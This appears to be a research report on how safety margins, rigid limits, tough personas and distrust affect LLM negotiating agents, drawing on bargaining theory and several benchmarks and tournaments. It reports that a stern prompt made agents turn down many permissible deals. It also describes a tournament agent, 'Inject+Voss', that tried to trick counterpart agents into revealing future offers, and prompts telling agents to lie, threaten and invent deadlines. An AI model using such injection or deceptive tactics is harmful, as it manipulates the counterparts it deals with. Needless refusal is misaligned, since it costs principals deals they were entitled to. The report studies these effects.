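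One way to do so is to charge the buyer the seller's cost and pay the seller the buyer's value. A trader's own report would then affect whether the trade happens but not the price, so the trader would gain nothing by lying. But the seller receives more than the buyer pays, and somebody has to subsidize the difference. When both values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the subsidy averages 1/6 per meeting, which equals the entire expected surplus. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no smaller subsidy would be enough.

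They also calculate that the best the two sides can do without a subsidy in this case is to trade only when the gap is at least 1/4. Chatterjee and Samuelson's simple sealed-bid game already reaches this limit, so more elaborate haggling could not improve on it.

The theorem doesn't apply when the buyer's value always exceeds the highest possible cost, because a fixed price in between lets every deal go through. It also doesn't cover the first example, where everyone knows the buyer's value is 1. A fixed price of 1 would lose no deals in that example. The loss arises only because the buyer chooses the price. Myerson and Satterthwaite give another case, in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. Selling at 2 whenever both agree achieves every deal that benefits both sides. No procedure can do this once every value in between has even a small probability.

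The assumption of risk neutrality also matters. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia show that two parties can trade efficiently if they are risk-averse enough, or if the payment changes their wealth enough to affect how much they value the good. They argue that realistic levels of risk aversion can be enough. These effects may make efficient trade possible when someone buys a house, but a firm whose agent makes thousands of small purchases is probably close to risk-neutral in each. Even where an efficient procedure exists, two agents haggling freely may not find it.

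More rounds of negotiation do not solve the problem either. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* notes that private information leads to inefficient bargaining in many economic models. In its own model, the two sides reveal their positions gradually, and faster when delay hurts them more. Some of the loss then comes from late agreements rather than failed negotiations.

The near-perfect agreement rates of ordinary LLM agents don't contradict the theorem, because they come from settings it does not cover. In Liang and Xu's experiment a profitable contract always existed, and the scripted counterpart in TERMS-Bench moves towards its limit whether or not that serves its interests. LLM agents also often settle for less than they could get, and an agent that does not press its advantage loses fewer deals. A firmer agent behaves more like the self-interested bargainers of the theory, so hardening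 should bring agreement rates closer to those the theory predicts.

### Limits that block good deals

A limit set exactly at the reservation price causes none of these losses. If the buyer would pay up to 100, a rule against paying more than 100 stops only bad deals. The losses begin when the limit differs from the reservation price, and adding a margin is only one way this can happen.

Even a strictly enforced limit can lead to bad decisions if it is out of date. Suppose the buyer set the limit at 100 because another shop sold an equally good bicycle for that price. If the other shop raises its price to 115, the buyer's reservation price rises to 115, and an agent that still refuses 105 loses its principal 10. If the other shop cuts its price to 90, an agent that accepts 95 overpays by 5.

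Liu tested the second failure with SovereignNegotiation-Bench, a benchmark in which the simulated principal tightens the limit at the third turn in 30% of situations. Of the agreements that LLM agents reached after such a change, 13% met the old limit but not the new one. Liu did not test the opposite change, in which the principal becomes willing to pay more, although that is the change that would cause lost deals.

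The benchmark also lets agents with strict limits lose fewer deals by consulting the principal. In one scenario, the agent negotiates a hospital bill of $5,450. It may agree to $2,650 or less on its own, must ask the principal about anything above that up to $3,600, and may never go higher. The lower figure works like a safety margin, but the agent can still ask about an offer of $3,000 instead of rejecting it. Asking takes only one turn because the simulated principal replies at once. If a real person replied the next morning, the offer might be gone.

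Separate limits on each issue can block good deals even when every limit is accurate. Suppose a firm is buying office chairs. A chair delivered in four weeks is worth 100 to the firm, plus 5 for each week earlier or minus 5 for each week later. The seller's cost also depends on the date, because a quick delivery requires overtime, while a late one lets the seller use a quiet period in the factory.

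| Delivery | Worth to the buyer | Cost to the seller | Surplus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 week | 115 | 105 | 10 |
| 4 weeks | 100 | 102 | none |
| 8 weeks | 80 | 70 | 10 |

The firm tells its agent to pay no more than 100 for the chair and to accept only delivery within four weeks. Both limits are sensible, since the firm would not pay more than 100 for delivery in four weeks or wait longer than that at a price of 100. But the seller needs at least 105 to deliver in one week, which is over the price limit, and delivery in eight weeks is too late. That leaves delivery in four weeks, which would cost the seller more than the chair is then worth to the firm. The agent walks away, although each side would have been 5 better off with delivery in one week at 110 or in eight weeks at 75.

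Loosening the separate limits does not solve the problem. To permit both of these packages, the firm would have to allow prices up to at least 110 and delivery up to eight weeks. The agent could then accept 110 for a chair that arrives in eight weeks and is worth only 80. A single limit on the whole package avoids both errors:

highest acceptable price = 120 − 5 × weeks until delivery.

This rule blocks every bad deal and no good one, but the principal has to know how much a week is worth. Firms often set limits issue by issue because different departments are responsible for price, delivery and payment terms. The practical loss may be smaller than the example suggests. Cosentino and colleagues found that current LLM agents make little use of what they learn about the other side's priorities, so they may rarely propose the trades that these limits forbid.

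### Rigid agents against scripted counterparts

The models above assume rational bargainers. Two benchmarks tested cruder forms of firmness by having simple programs negotiate with scripted counterparts, and their results differ greatly.

In SovereignNegotiation-Bench, the counterpart almost always walked out on the agent that never concedes. That agent succeeded in 13% of the scenarios, compared with 92% for the careful scripted agent. An agent succeeded if it reached an acceptable deal when one existed, or no deal when none did, without breaking the principal's limit, acting without a required approval or revealing confidential facts.

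Liu, Zhang and colleagues also tested agents that concede at a constant rate. In TERMS-Bench, each of these agents moves a fixed fraction of the remaining distance towards its own limit with every offer. If that fraction is 1%, the agent has covered less than a tenth of the original distance after ten offers.

| Benchmark | Scripted agent | Negotiations ending in a deal | Agent's surplus score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
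| SovereignNegotiation-Bench | Never concedes | 3% | 0.02 |
| SovereignNegotiation-Bench | Concedes in 10% steps | 10% | 0.07 |
| SovereignNegotiation-Bench | Concedes in 30% steps | 18% | 0.10 |
| SovereignNegotiation-Bench | Careful | 82% | 0.70 |
| TERMS-Bench | Concedes 1% per offer | 92.2% | 0.273 |
| TERMS-Bench | Concedes 10% per offer | 94.5% | 0.290 |
| TERMS-Bench | Concedes 30% per offer | 99.9% | 0.387 |

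The two halves of the table use different scales. Liu's deal rates include scenarios that should fail, unlike those for TERMS-Bench, and the two benchmarks measure surplus differently. But these differences cannot explain why an almost rigid agent closes 92% of its deals in one benchmark while a completely rigid one closes 3% in the other.

The counterparts' rules explain much more. The TERMS-Bench script never ends a negotiation over an offer it could profitably take, and it keeps moving towards its own limit, so a stubborn agent can often wait for an acceptable offer. Liu's counterpart leaves after two excessive demands in a row, which an agent that never moves from an extreme opening demand is almost certain to make. Liu counts a demand as excessive if it exceeds the most the counterpart could accept by more than 15% of the scenario's price scale. With a threshold of 50%, the same agent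 would presumably have lost fewer deals.

Liu's counterpart also raises its maximum payment when the agent shares relevant evidence, such as a receipt, and again when the agent asks for a supervisor and one is available. The careful agent does both. The agents with constant concessions do neither, and even the one that concedes in 30% steps reached a deal in only 18% of the scenarios. This suggests that lowering the demand was often not enough, because the counterpart's maximum was still below the principal's limit. These agents' poor results are therefore weak evidence against firmness on price. A person who wants a refund may do better by showing the receipt and holding firm than by asking for less money.

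The more rigid agents in TERMS-Bench lost deals without getting better prices in the ones they closed. The agent that conceded 1% per offer kept an average of 0.296 of the surplus in its closed deals, while the one that conceded 30% kept 0.387. Conceding slowly is only part of being firm, because the final price also depends on which of the counterpart's offers an agent accepts. GLM-5.1 closed about as many deals as the agent that conceded 10%, but its average share of the surplus in those deals was more than twice as large.

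Neither script shows how many deals a firm agent would lose in a real market. To predict that, a company would need to know how readily its own counterparts walk away. A used-car dealer with three other customers waiting might leave after one insulting offer, but a supplier with a warehouse full of unsold stock might wait for weeks.

### A stern prompt and a check in software

Liu tested hardening more directly on the same benchmark by giving one LLM several kinds of protection in identical scenarios. The LLM was Qwen3.5-9B, a small, openly available model, with its extended reasoning switched off. One version added a checklist of the agent's duties to the prompt. Another added a much sterner prompt from PrincipalBench, a benchmark for agents' loyalty to their principals. In a third, software checked binding steps such as accepting an offer.

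| Version | Deals | Surplus score | Deals beyond the limit | Steps without approval | Success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary prompt | 59% | 0.13 | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Checklist of duties | 55% | 0.10 | 3% | 8% | 30% |
| PrincipalBench prompt | 26% | 0.04 | 3% | 3% | 23% |
| Software check | 54% | 0.16 | 0% | 2% | 33% |

The PrincipalBench prompt more than halved the number of deals. It tells the agent to regard the counterpart as an adversarial stranger, to treat urgency and emotional appeals as tactics, and to keep its figures "strictly inside" the principal's limit. With a ceiling of $2,600, for example, the agent should offer $2,500, and with a floor of $12,000 it should not accept $12,000. This gap is a safety margin, although it is meant to keep the limit secret.

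Most of the lost deals were not ones the agent should have refused. The deal rate fell by 33 percentage points, while deals beyond the limit fell by only one point and steps without approval by nine. Allowing for rounding, at least 20 of the 33 points must therefore come from agreements that respected both the limit and the approval rules. Some of these may have involved the disclosure of private facts, which the stern prompt reduced from 54% of negotiations to 35%. The remaining deals were no better on average. Dividing the surplus score by the deal rate gives roughly 0.2 per deal with the ordinary prompt and about 0.15 with the stern one.

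The software check came much closer to blocking only bad deals. It eliminated agreements beyond the limit and nearly all unauthorized steps, while the deal rate fell by five points and the surplus score rose slightly. But overall success rose only from 30% to 33%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The check did not cover the agent's messages, so the agent still revealed private facts in 57% of negotiations.

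The contrast is large, but it does not isolate the effect of the margin, because the stern prompt also includes instructions to be secretive, distrustful and brief, which Liu did not test separately. His choice of counterpart may also exaggerate the damage. The counterpart offers more when the agent produces evidence, and an agent told to say less when in doubt could easily withhold the receipt. The same prompt might lose fewer deals in a simple price negotiation where the agent has no useful evidence to show. A stronger model than Qwen3.5-9B might also follow the instructions with better judgment.

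## Do tough personas gain more than they lose?

The stern prompt in Liu's benchmark combined several kinds of hardening, so its poor results don't show what a tough manner does by itself. A test of manner alone would need many agents that run on the same model and bargain over the same goods but behave differently. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran a public competition that came close to this. Their results suggest that cold agents lose deals, but assertive ones mostly don't.

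### A tournament of prompts

For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) invited people from around the world to write instructions for negotiating agents, which then bargained with each other. In a preliminary round, 254 agents negotiated the price of a used table. In the final round, 197 agents negotiated the price of a used chair, an employment contract and a rental contract. Every agent met every other agent in its round in both roles, for a total of 180,098 negotiations across the two rounds.

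The agents all ran on GPT-4o-mini. Each prompt opened by telling the model to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation and to base its behavior entirely on the participant's advice. In pilot tests, this opening made the model follow the advice more closely. Personas were therefore unusually likely to affect the results of this competition.

The chair exercise resembles the bicycle sale. The buyer could get a similar chair from a store for $120, and the seller could sell this one back to the store for $40. Any price in between would benefit both sides, so every impasse lost the $80 surplus. The agents agreed in only 68% of these negotiations, so they lost an average of about $26 per negotiation.

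They did about as badly in the other exercises, with agreement rates of 75% for the table, 69% for the employment contract and 63% for the rental contract. In the contract exercises, an impasse left each side with 500 points, while the average deal gave each side more than 2,000.

The organizers rewarded agents for how much they earned, but also for the joint value they created, the impression they left on the counterpart and how few messages they used. Participants therefore had some reason to be pleasant, which a firm buying supplies might not have.

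### Cold and dominant are different things

To compare the personas, Vaccaro and colleagues had a stronger model, GPT-4.5, rate each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Warmth meant being friendly and sympathetic and showing empathy for the other side's needs. Dominance meant being assertive, firm or forceful in pursuing one's own interests. A prompt could score high on both. One researcher rated a fifth of the prompts by hand, and these ratings agreed well with the model's.

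They then estimated how an agent's results varied with each score while the other stayed the same. For the chance of a deal, the equation was

log(chance of a deal / chance of an impasse) = β₀ + β₁ × warmth + β₂ × dominance.

They used a linear model to predict money and points from the same two scores. They fitted it once to all negotiations, to estimate what an agent can expect per negotiation, and once to completed deals only, to estimate what it gains per deal. The estimates imply the following differences between two agents whose prompts are 50 points apart on one scale.

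| Exercise | 50 points warmer: per deal | 50 points warmer: per negotiation | 50 points more dominant: per deal | 50 points more dominant: per negotiation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Table | −$6 | +$6 | +$0.50 (unclear) | −$1 (unclear) |
| Chair | −$1 (unclear) | +$3 | +$4 | +$3 |
| Employment | −33 points | +112 points | +28 points | +26 points (unclear) |
| Rental | −90 points | +226 points | +10 points (unclear) | −17 points (unclear) |

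"Unclear" marks differences that could easily be due to chance. For scale, the average agent gained $37 per table negotiation, $28 per chair negotiation, 1,634 points per employment negotiation and 1,900 per rental negotiation.

Warmer agents closed more deals in all four exercises, which more than made up for the worse terms they accepted. In the rental exercise, an agent with a prompt 50 points warmer earned about 90 fewer points per deal. But its deal rate was higher, by roughly 12 percentage points judging from the joint totals, so it earned 226 more points per negotiation.

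Dominance had no clear effect on the agreement rate in any exercise. When they reached a deal, dominant agents got better terms for the chair and the employment contract, but not clearly for the table or the rental contract. In the chair exercise, they did better even after counting their impasses. Negotiations averaged 11 messages, and 50 extra points of dominance went with about two more.

A tough persona is usually both more dominant and colder. Based on the sum of the estimates, including the unclear ones, an agent 50 points more dominant and 50 points colder would break even when negotiating over the chair. It would lose about a fifth of its gains when negotiating over the table, 5% of its points on the employment contract and 13% on the rental contract. On these figures, a tough persona loses more than it gains, and nearly all of the loss comes from coldness.

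Dominant agents lost few deals, yet the organizers' public accounts stress that aggression leads to failed negotiations. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Walsh reports that aggressive agents sometimes secured strong terms but were more likely to end in an impasse. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the dominance score measures something milder than aggression. The examples given to GPT-4.5 were about making a strong opening offer, using one's alternatives as leverage and answering counter-offers to one's own advantage. A courteous professional does all of these, so a prompt could score high for dominance just by giving competent advice.

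### How warmth helped

Warm agents thanked their counterparts more and asked more questions. A 50-point increase in warmth came with about one extra question in every five messages. In the contract exercises, the joint value of a completed deal hardly varied with warmth, although questions could have revealed what the other side cared about and led to better trades. Warm agents created more value because they reached agreement more often.

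Counterparts also liked warm agents better, almost entirely because those negotiations ended in a deal more often. After each negotiation, the counterpart agent rated the experience on a questionnaire that psychologists use with people. In the table exercise, 50 points of warmth raised that rating by about half a point. Among completed deals, the difference was only 0.02 points, on an average of nearly 5.7.

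People would probably react more strongly to insults than AI agents would. Vaccaro and colleagues had an AI agent read 228 accounts of negotiations involving people and guess how each person had rated the experience. The guesses correlated moderately with the real ratings (0.58). That gives some reason to think that people and LLMs judge negotiations in similar ways, but it doesn't show how often a person would walk out on a rude agent. The organizers also had people bargain against the competition's agents, but their main results on warmth and dominance come from negotiations between AI agents.

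### The agent that turned down $125

The competition's best-known failure was an agent called "The Art of the Deal", which scored 100 for dominance and 0 for warmth. Its prompt told it to open with extreme demands, attack the opponent personally, invent deadlines and never show weakness. *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (MIT Sloan, 2026) reports that other agents routinely walked away from it, and that it gained little because it reached so few agreements.

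In one of its negotiations, the agent was selling the chair and opened at $150. The buyer offered $125, which was already $5 more than the store charged. The agent had mentioned that the store would pay it only $40, but it called the offer too low and held out for $140. The buyer then dropped to $120, the agent called that "laughable", and the buyer left to buy from the store. By refusing $125, the agent gave up a gain of $85, which is more than the entire surplus.

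In its parting message, the buyer objected to the price, not the insults, saying that it could not agree to $140 and would pay $120 at the store. A polite agent that insisted on $140 might well have lost the same deal. Another participant's agent, "Loser", was instructed only to be the worst negotiator possible. It refused to go below $200, without threats or abuse, and its buyer walked away too. These are only two examples, but in both the demand alone is enough to explain the impasse.

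"Therapist 2.0" was prompted to act as a therapist whose main goal is to build rapport, and it scored 95 for warmth. It also scored 85 for dominance, because it was prompted to make an extreme first offer, ignore the counterpart's first offer and never reveal its own limit. In one negotiation over a chair, it opened at $150, as "The Art of the Deal" had. It asked about the buyer's plans for the chair, complimented them, and lowered its price to $135, $130, $128 and finally $126, with a small cushion included.

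The friendlier seller thus got $126, while the ruthless one got $40 from the store. The comparison is loose because they faced different buyers, but the main difference between the two conversations is that "Therapist 2.0" kept adjusting its price and "The Art of the Deal" stopped at a price that nobody with access to the store should pay.

But this was probably a bad deal for the buyer's principal. The buyer could have bought a similar chair for $120, so unless the cushion was worth $6, it would have done better to walk away. A negotiator can exploit a weak counterpart by being warm, and an agent hardened only against threats and insults would not be ready for that.

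Warm personas can also give away things that the scores leave out. The organizers scored agents in the furniture exercises on price alone, so the cushion did not lower the score of "Therapist 2.0". The prompt for "Mr. Nice Guy", another very warm agent, suggested offering to build the counterpart's website for free. A principal who had to keep that promise could lose far more than the $80 at stake.

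### The winner prepared

The overall winner, "NegoMate", succeeded mostly because it prepared well. Its prompt required it to write a long analysis before bargaining and hide it from the other side. The analysis covered its goals, the importance of each issue, what the counterpart might want, its opening position and its walk-away point. Across the two contract exercises, it earned the most points of any agent, about 2,171 per negotiation against an average of 1,767, and left the second-best impression on its counterparts.

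"NegoMate" could also be firm. When it sold the chair, its notes set a floor of $100, although the store's offer made any price above $40 worth taking. This $60 safety margin covered three quarters of the whole range, so a buyer with a similar margin would have made a deal impossible. This buyer agreed to $100, which gave the seller $60 of the $80 surplus. The agent also made mistakes. At one point it accepted a $100 offer that the buyer had already lowered to $90, and then asked for $110.

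A polite agent with a carefully chosen walk-away point can therefore gain what people hope to gain from toughness. It is harder to say how much of the advantage came from the analysis. GPT-4o-mini reasons at length before answering only when prompted to, but many newer models do so by default, so the same prompt might add little for them.

### Reasons to discount the tournament

Vaccaro and colleagues did not assign warmth or dominance at random. Participants wrote whole prompts, so those who asked for empathy may also have given better advice on other matters. The cold group also included "Loser", which is not evidence about toughness. A cleaner test would be to take one good prompt, rewrite only its tone, and run both versions against the same counterparts.

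A stubborn agent tends to close only with counterparts that give in, so its prices in completed deals look better partly because they come from easier opponents. An average over completed deals also leaves out its failures with everyone else. Per-negotiation figures are safer for a principal to rely on because they include every opponent.

GPT-4o-mini is also a poor guide to what a capable agent would do. It reached only 52.2% of the good deals in TERMS-Bench without a persona, and here it made mistakes that no sensible bargainer would make. In one conversation, "Mr. Nice Guy" asked $100 for the chair, and the buyer asked whether it would consider a price closer to the $120 charged by the store. Instead of accepting the higher price, the seller cut its price to $90 and eventually took $80. When both sides make mistakes like this, a cheerful tone may help by keeping the conversation going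 until they reach an acceptable price, but agents that can do the arithmetic need that help less.

The competition had no version of the agent with a neutral prompt either. Warmer agents closed more deals than colder ones, but we can't tell how many deals a given persona lost compared with an agent given no instructions about tone.

Agreement may become less likely when everyone becomes tougher. After seeing their first-round results, participants who entered both rounds made their prompts less warm and more dominant on average. The agreement rate then fell from 75% for the table to 68% for the chair. Vaccaro and colleagues attribute the lower final-round rates to more complex exercises, but the chair negotiation, like the table negotiation, involved only a price. Harder prompts may have contributed, and so may the smaller surplus, since the average gains imply that the table deal was worth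 about $100 to the pair and the chair deal only $80.

### When the instructions made no visible difference

Anthropic reached a different result in its office market, where participants chose how their agents should bargain. Some wanted their agents to be friendly to colleagues, and others wanted them to haggle hard. Claude later read the interviews where participants gave these instructions and marked who had asked for aggression. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, once for real and three times for research, and the agents completed 782 deals in total.

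Items from aggressive sellers were an estimated 5.2 percentage points more likely to sell, a difference that chance could easily produce. The items they sold went for about $6 more, but these sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher before the market opened. Once Anthropic accounted for this, little of the price gap remained. Aggressive buyers paid an estimated 56 cents more than others, which isn't a clear effect either.

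However, the market had only 69 participants, too few to detect a moderate effect. The p-value reported for sales implies a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way, so aggression could have reduced the chance of a sale by up to 8 points or raised it by up to 18. For buyers, the margin of error is about $4 on a median price of $12. Anthropic notes some tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that the way people prompt their agents does affect the results.

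The choice of model had a clearer effect. In two of the four markets, Anthropic randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.5, its best model at the time, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The same person completed about two more deals when Opus represented them. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. This fits the pattern in TERMS-Bench, where the best models got better prices without losing many deals.

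Apart from chance, the most important reason aggression did so little harm in the office and coldness so much in the tournament is probably that the office agents had many potential partners. If a rude seller drives away one buyer, another may still take the item, and the lost deal won't show in the count of items sold. In the tournament, each negotiation had only one counterpart, so walking away ended the negotiation.

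The instructions were also milder than those in "The Art of the Deal," which told agents to lie and threaten. "Negotiate hard and lowball at first" is ordinary haggling. Most of the goods were cheap, the buyers and sellers were colleagues, and Anthropic did not try to make the market adversarial. Agents there have little reason to let a deal fail over $3.

A stronger model may also keep its persona from interfering with its judgment. One participant asked his agent to talk like a down-on-his-luck cowboy, and it did so while bargaining a folding bicycle down from $75 to $65. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the agents followed their instructions well. It does show that they followed instructions about style, but an agent could sound tough and still accept the same prices as before, in which case the persona would neither gain nor lose anything.

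### When toughness pays

Jared Curhan, who helped run the MIT competition, tells Walsh that "warmth may matter less when the power imbalance is extreme," because a party with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating even when the other side is disrespectful.

In the chair example, a demand of $140 was hopeless because the buyer could pay $120 at the store. If the nearest alternative had cost $200, the agent could have made the same demand in the same manner and gained the seller $100. The deal would have left the buyer $60 better off than no deal, so a rational buyer who expected nothing better would have accepted it.

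Toughness also works only if the counterpart gives way, and even one with poor alternatives may refuse. The tournament's clearest example of successful toughness is an agent called "Inject+Voss", which came second in the amount it gained for itself. It first tried to trick the counterpart into listing its future offers. If that failed, it answered every offer by asking "how am I supposed to do that?" and accepted only after the counterpart had stopped conceding and repeated exactly the same offer five times.

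This worked because the other agents tended to keep talking and improving their offers. The tough agent was also firm without being hostile, since its prompt told it never to end the conversation. Its counterparts still disliked it, and it ranked in the bottom 12% for the impression it left. That doesn't hurt the principal in a single sale, but a supplier that expects the same treatment next year may raise its prices or stop answering. Vaccaro and colleagues tested only one-off negotiations, so they could not measure such losses.

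The break-even calculation from the bicycle example shows roughly how many deals a tougher agent can lose without doing worse overall. If a seller's agent closes 68% of its chair negotiations at an average price of $80, a tougher one that averages $100 earns more as long as it closes more than about 45%. It may well do so against buyers who have no alternative. But the higher price comes from asking for more and conceding slowly, which a polite agent can also do. Insults and threats would be worth adding only if they won further concessions, and nothing in the tournament suggests that they did.

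As with the bicycle, the buyers' side would bear nearly all of the loss from the failed deals. If the buyers' principals respond by making their agents tougher, those agents will stop giving way, and the seller can no longer count on closing even 45% of negotiations.

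## What does distrust of the counterpart's messages cost?

A distrustful agent gives less weight to what its counterpart says, which is different from bargaining hard. Instructing a buyer's agent to ignore any claim it cannot check protects the buyer from lies. But sellers also make true claims that nobody can check, such as that a price is their lowest or that they care more about quick payment than about the price. An agent that ignores these claims can lose a deal or settle for worse terms than it needed to.

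### A final offer that may be a bluff

Suppose a good is worth 100 to the buyer, and the seller asks 80 and calls that price final. If the seller is bluffing, it will come down to 70 when the buyer refuses. If the claim is true, the seller leaves. Accepting earns the buyer 20. Refusing earns 30 if the claim is a bluff and nothing if it is true, so

expected gain from refusing = 30 × chance of a bluff.

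Refusing is the better choice only if the chance that the seller is lying is above two thirds. An agent that estimates this chance at 60% should still pay the 80, even though a lie is more likely than not.

How sure the agent should be of a bluff before refusing depends on how much the buyer would lose if the deal failed. If the good is worth 200 to the buyer, accepting earns 120 and a successful refusal earns 130, so the agent should refuse only if it is more than 92% sure of a bluff. If the good is worth 85, accepting earns 5 and a successful refusal earns 15, so the agent should refuse if the chance of a bluff is above one third. An instruction to treat every final offer with the same suspicion therefore does the most damage on the deals worth most to the principal.

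Claims about deadlines work the same way. In this example, the buyer would gain 20 by buying now and could save another 5 by comparing prices overnight, but the seller says that another customer is coming later today. Waiting earns the buyer 25 if the deadline is invented and nothing if it is real, so the buyer should wait only if the chance of a real deadline is below one fifth.

A claim can also be useful even if it is often false. Suppose a quarter of sellers asking 80 will go no lower, and they always say so. The other three quarters would accept 70, but a third of them also call 80 final. Half of all sellers then tell the buyer that 80 is final, and half of those are bluffing.

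| Buyer's agent | Gain after hearing "final" | Gain otherwise | Average gain | Deals lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always accepts 80 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0% |
| Ignores the word and always refuses | 15 | 30 | 22.5 | 25% |
| Accepts only after hearing "final" | 20 | 30 | 25 | 0% |

The agent that ignores the seller's word loses every deal with a truthful seller, and it earns less than an agent that considers a word that is false half the time. Its principal may still be satisfied with it, because it does better than the agent that always accepts.

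But sellers may adapt. Once they notice that saying "final" gets them 80, more of them will say it. If they all do, the word no longer distinguishes honest sellers from bluffers, the chance of a bluff rises to 75%, and the agent should refuse again. Honest sellers then cannot make themselves believed, and they lose deals because other sellers bluff. They may protect themselves by opening at 90 and coming down to 80, which takes longer and makes the opening price less informative too.

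Refusing a profitable "final" offer makes sense only if another offer can follow. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) includes a negotiation in which none could. A GPT-5.1 buyer valued the good at 26.6, and the seller, Claude Sonnet 5, had a cost of 22.4. The buyer offered 23.3 and then 25, and each time the seller replied that the price was below its cost, though it had calculated in its private notes that 25 would earn it 2.6. Partly because of these replies, the buyer estimated in its own notes that the seller's cost was somewhat above 25. It then offered 26 as the very best it could do, which was nearly true. This was the fifth of six allowed messages, so the seller could only accept or end up with nothing. It refused, repeating that the price was below its cost, and the two sides lost a combined surplus of 4.2. This is a single conversation, but refusing was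 a mistake however much the seller trusted the buyer, because even if the 26 was a bluff, there was no later round in which to get a better price.

### When a seller's yes is bad news

In these examples, the buyer knew what the good was worth to it. Distrust is easier to justify when the seller knows more about the good than the buyer does. William Samuelson and Max Bazerman described such a case in 1985, known as the "acquiring a company" problem.

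A company is worth between 0 and 100 to its owner, with every value equally likely, and only the owner knows the value. The company would be worth 50% more under the buyer's management. The buyer makes one offer, and the owner accepts if it is at least what the company is worth to them.

An offer of 60 loses the buyer 9 on average. Owners whose companies are worth more than 60 to them will refuse, so the buyer can get only companies worth between 0 and 60 to their owners. These are worth 30 on average to their owners and 45 to the buyer, who therefore loses an average of 15 per purchase. Owners accept 60% of the time, which makes the average loss per offer 9. A buyer who reasons from the average company, worth 50 to the owner and 75 to the buyer, would wrongly expect to earn about 15, because that average includes companies whose owners would refuse the offer.

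The same thing happens at any price b up to 100. The chance of acceptance is b/100, and the average company that the buyer gets is worth ¾b to it, so

buyer's expected gain = (b/100) × (¾b − b) = −b²/400.

The buyer's best offer is zero, so the value that a sale would have created is lost. Every possible sale would have created some, 25 on average. But the buyer couldn't recover any of it by being more trusting. If the owner says the company is worth 90, the buyer learns nothing from the claim, because every owner would like the buyer to believe it.

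Evidence changes the result. If audited accounts show that the company is worth 60 to its owner, and therefore 90 to the buyer, any price in between benefits both. An agent that demands proof can make this deal, but not if it treats everything from the seller, including the accounts, as a tactic.

How suspicious the buyer should be also depends on how much value the sale would create. If each company were worth two and a half times as much to the buyer as to the owner, an offer of 100 would buy every company, and the average one would be worth 125 to the buyer. The buyer would gain 25 on average without trusting anything the owner said. If each company were worth exactly twice as much to the buyer, the buyer would break even on average.

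This problem is milder for an agent buying a used bicycle, whose owner may know that the frame is cracked, and mostly absent for an agent buying a new chair from a catalogue. If the chair seller accepts 75 at once, the buyer has probably paid more than it had to, but the chair's value hasn't changed. A principal who makes an agent suspicious of every quick acceptance would be treating the chair purchase like the company purchase, and could lose good deals.

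### Friendly words and worse prices

Paying attention to a counterpart's messages could also hurt LLM agents because they react badly to them. Zhang and colleagues tested this in TERMS-Bench, where the wording of the scripted counterpart's messages has no effect on its prices. In two of the script's six versions, the tone revealed the counterpart's stance. A conciliatory counterpart tended to sound warm and willing to concede, and an aggressive one cold and pressing. Two other versions bargained by the same rules but always sounded neutral, so any systematic difference in results came from the wording.

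All 13 models captured less of the surplus when the counterpart's messages were informative. The losses ranged from 0.009 of the surplus for GPT-5.4 to 0.063 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, although an appendix to the same paper lists 0.072 for GPT-5.5. The difference was statistically significant for nine of the models. Claude's loss was about 9% of its average share.

These losses came mostly from worse prices. Claude reached no agreement in about eight of its 1,200 negotiations with a bargaining range. Even if all eight had involved informative messages, they would explain only about a quarter of its loss, and the counterpart gained the rest. Giving the counterpart's messages less weight would have helped Claude's principal at the counterpart's expense and added little to their combined surplus.

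The counterpart's messages were accurate, so the agents could have benefited from them. Under the script's rules, a conciliatory counterpart becomes more likely to accept when the agent has hardly moved, while an aggressive one holds back more after the agent concedes quickly. A warm message was therefore a reason to hold firm. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the agents instead conceded too much to friendly counterparts, and that messages applying pressure made their bargaining brittle.

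The loss shrank for all 11 models retested with Amazon prices, and it disappeared for three of them. Claude's fell from 0.063 to 0.021 and GPT-5.5's from 0.072 to 0.004. The agents could see the product's usual price and historical range, which Zhang and colleagues think made them rely less on how the counterpart sounded. If so, a principal can give the agent a reliable price to compare offers against and get much of the benefit of distrust without requiring it to disbelieve anyone.

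The comparison also gives little evidence about an agent whose prompt tells it to be suspicious, because it changed how the counterpart wrote and not the agent's instructions. A suspicious agent may ignore a friendly tone and also reject prices it would otherwise have accepted. The informative messages differed from the neutral ones in tone and posture, and the negotiation was over a single price. The counterpart's offers already moved towards its limit, so an agent could do well by watching the offers alone.

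### Priorities that have to be shared

Prices alone reveal much less when there are several things to trade. Erdogan and colleagues had pairs of agents exchange goods that the two agents valued differently. In one market, agent A starts with two units of good X and one of good Y, and agent B starts with one X and two Y. A values an X at 45 and a Y at 55, while B values an X at 95 and a Y at 5. Three possible exchanges would benefit both agents.

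| Exchange | A's gain | B's gain | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One X for one Y | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Two X for two Y | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| One X for two Y | 65 | 85 | 150 |

To find the best exchange for the pair, A only has to know that B prefers X. If B says so but A doesn't believe it, A may cautiously swap just one unit each, and the pair would miss half of the gains. If A also knows B's exact values, it can see that B would still gain by giving up both units of Y for a single X. A would then gain 65 instead of 20, but the pair's combined gain would fall by 50.

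Erdogan and colleagues published three conversations between copies of Claude Sonnet 5 that followed this pattern. The agents swapped one unit each when they knew only their own values, two units each when they also knew the other's ranking, and one unit for two when they knew each other's exact values. They chose the example to illustrate the point, and it is not typical of the model. Across 90 markets with two goods, Claude Sonnet 5 pairs achieved 72.1% of the maximum gains with rankings alone and 85.6% with exact values. For GPT-6 Sol, the share fell from 97.7% to 90.8%. It had found nearly all the gains from the rankings, so exact values could add little except a better idea of how much to demand.

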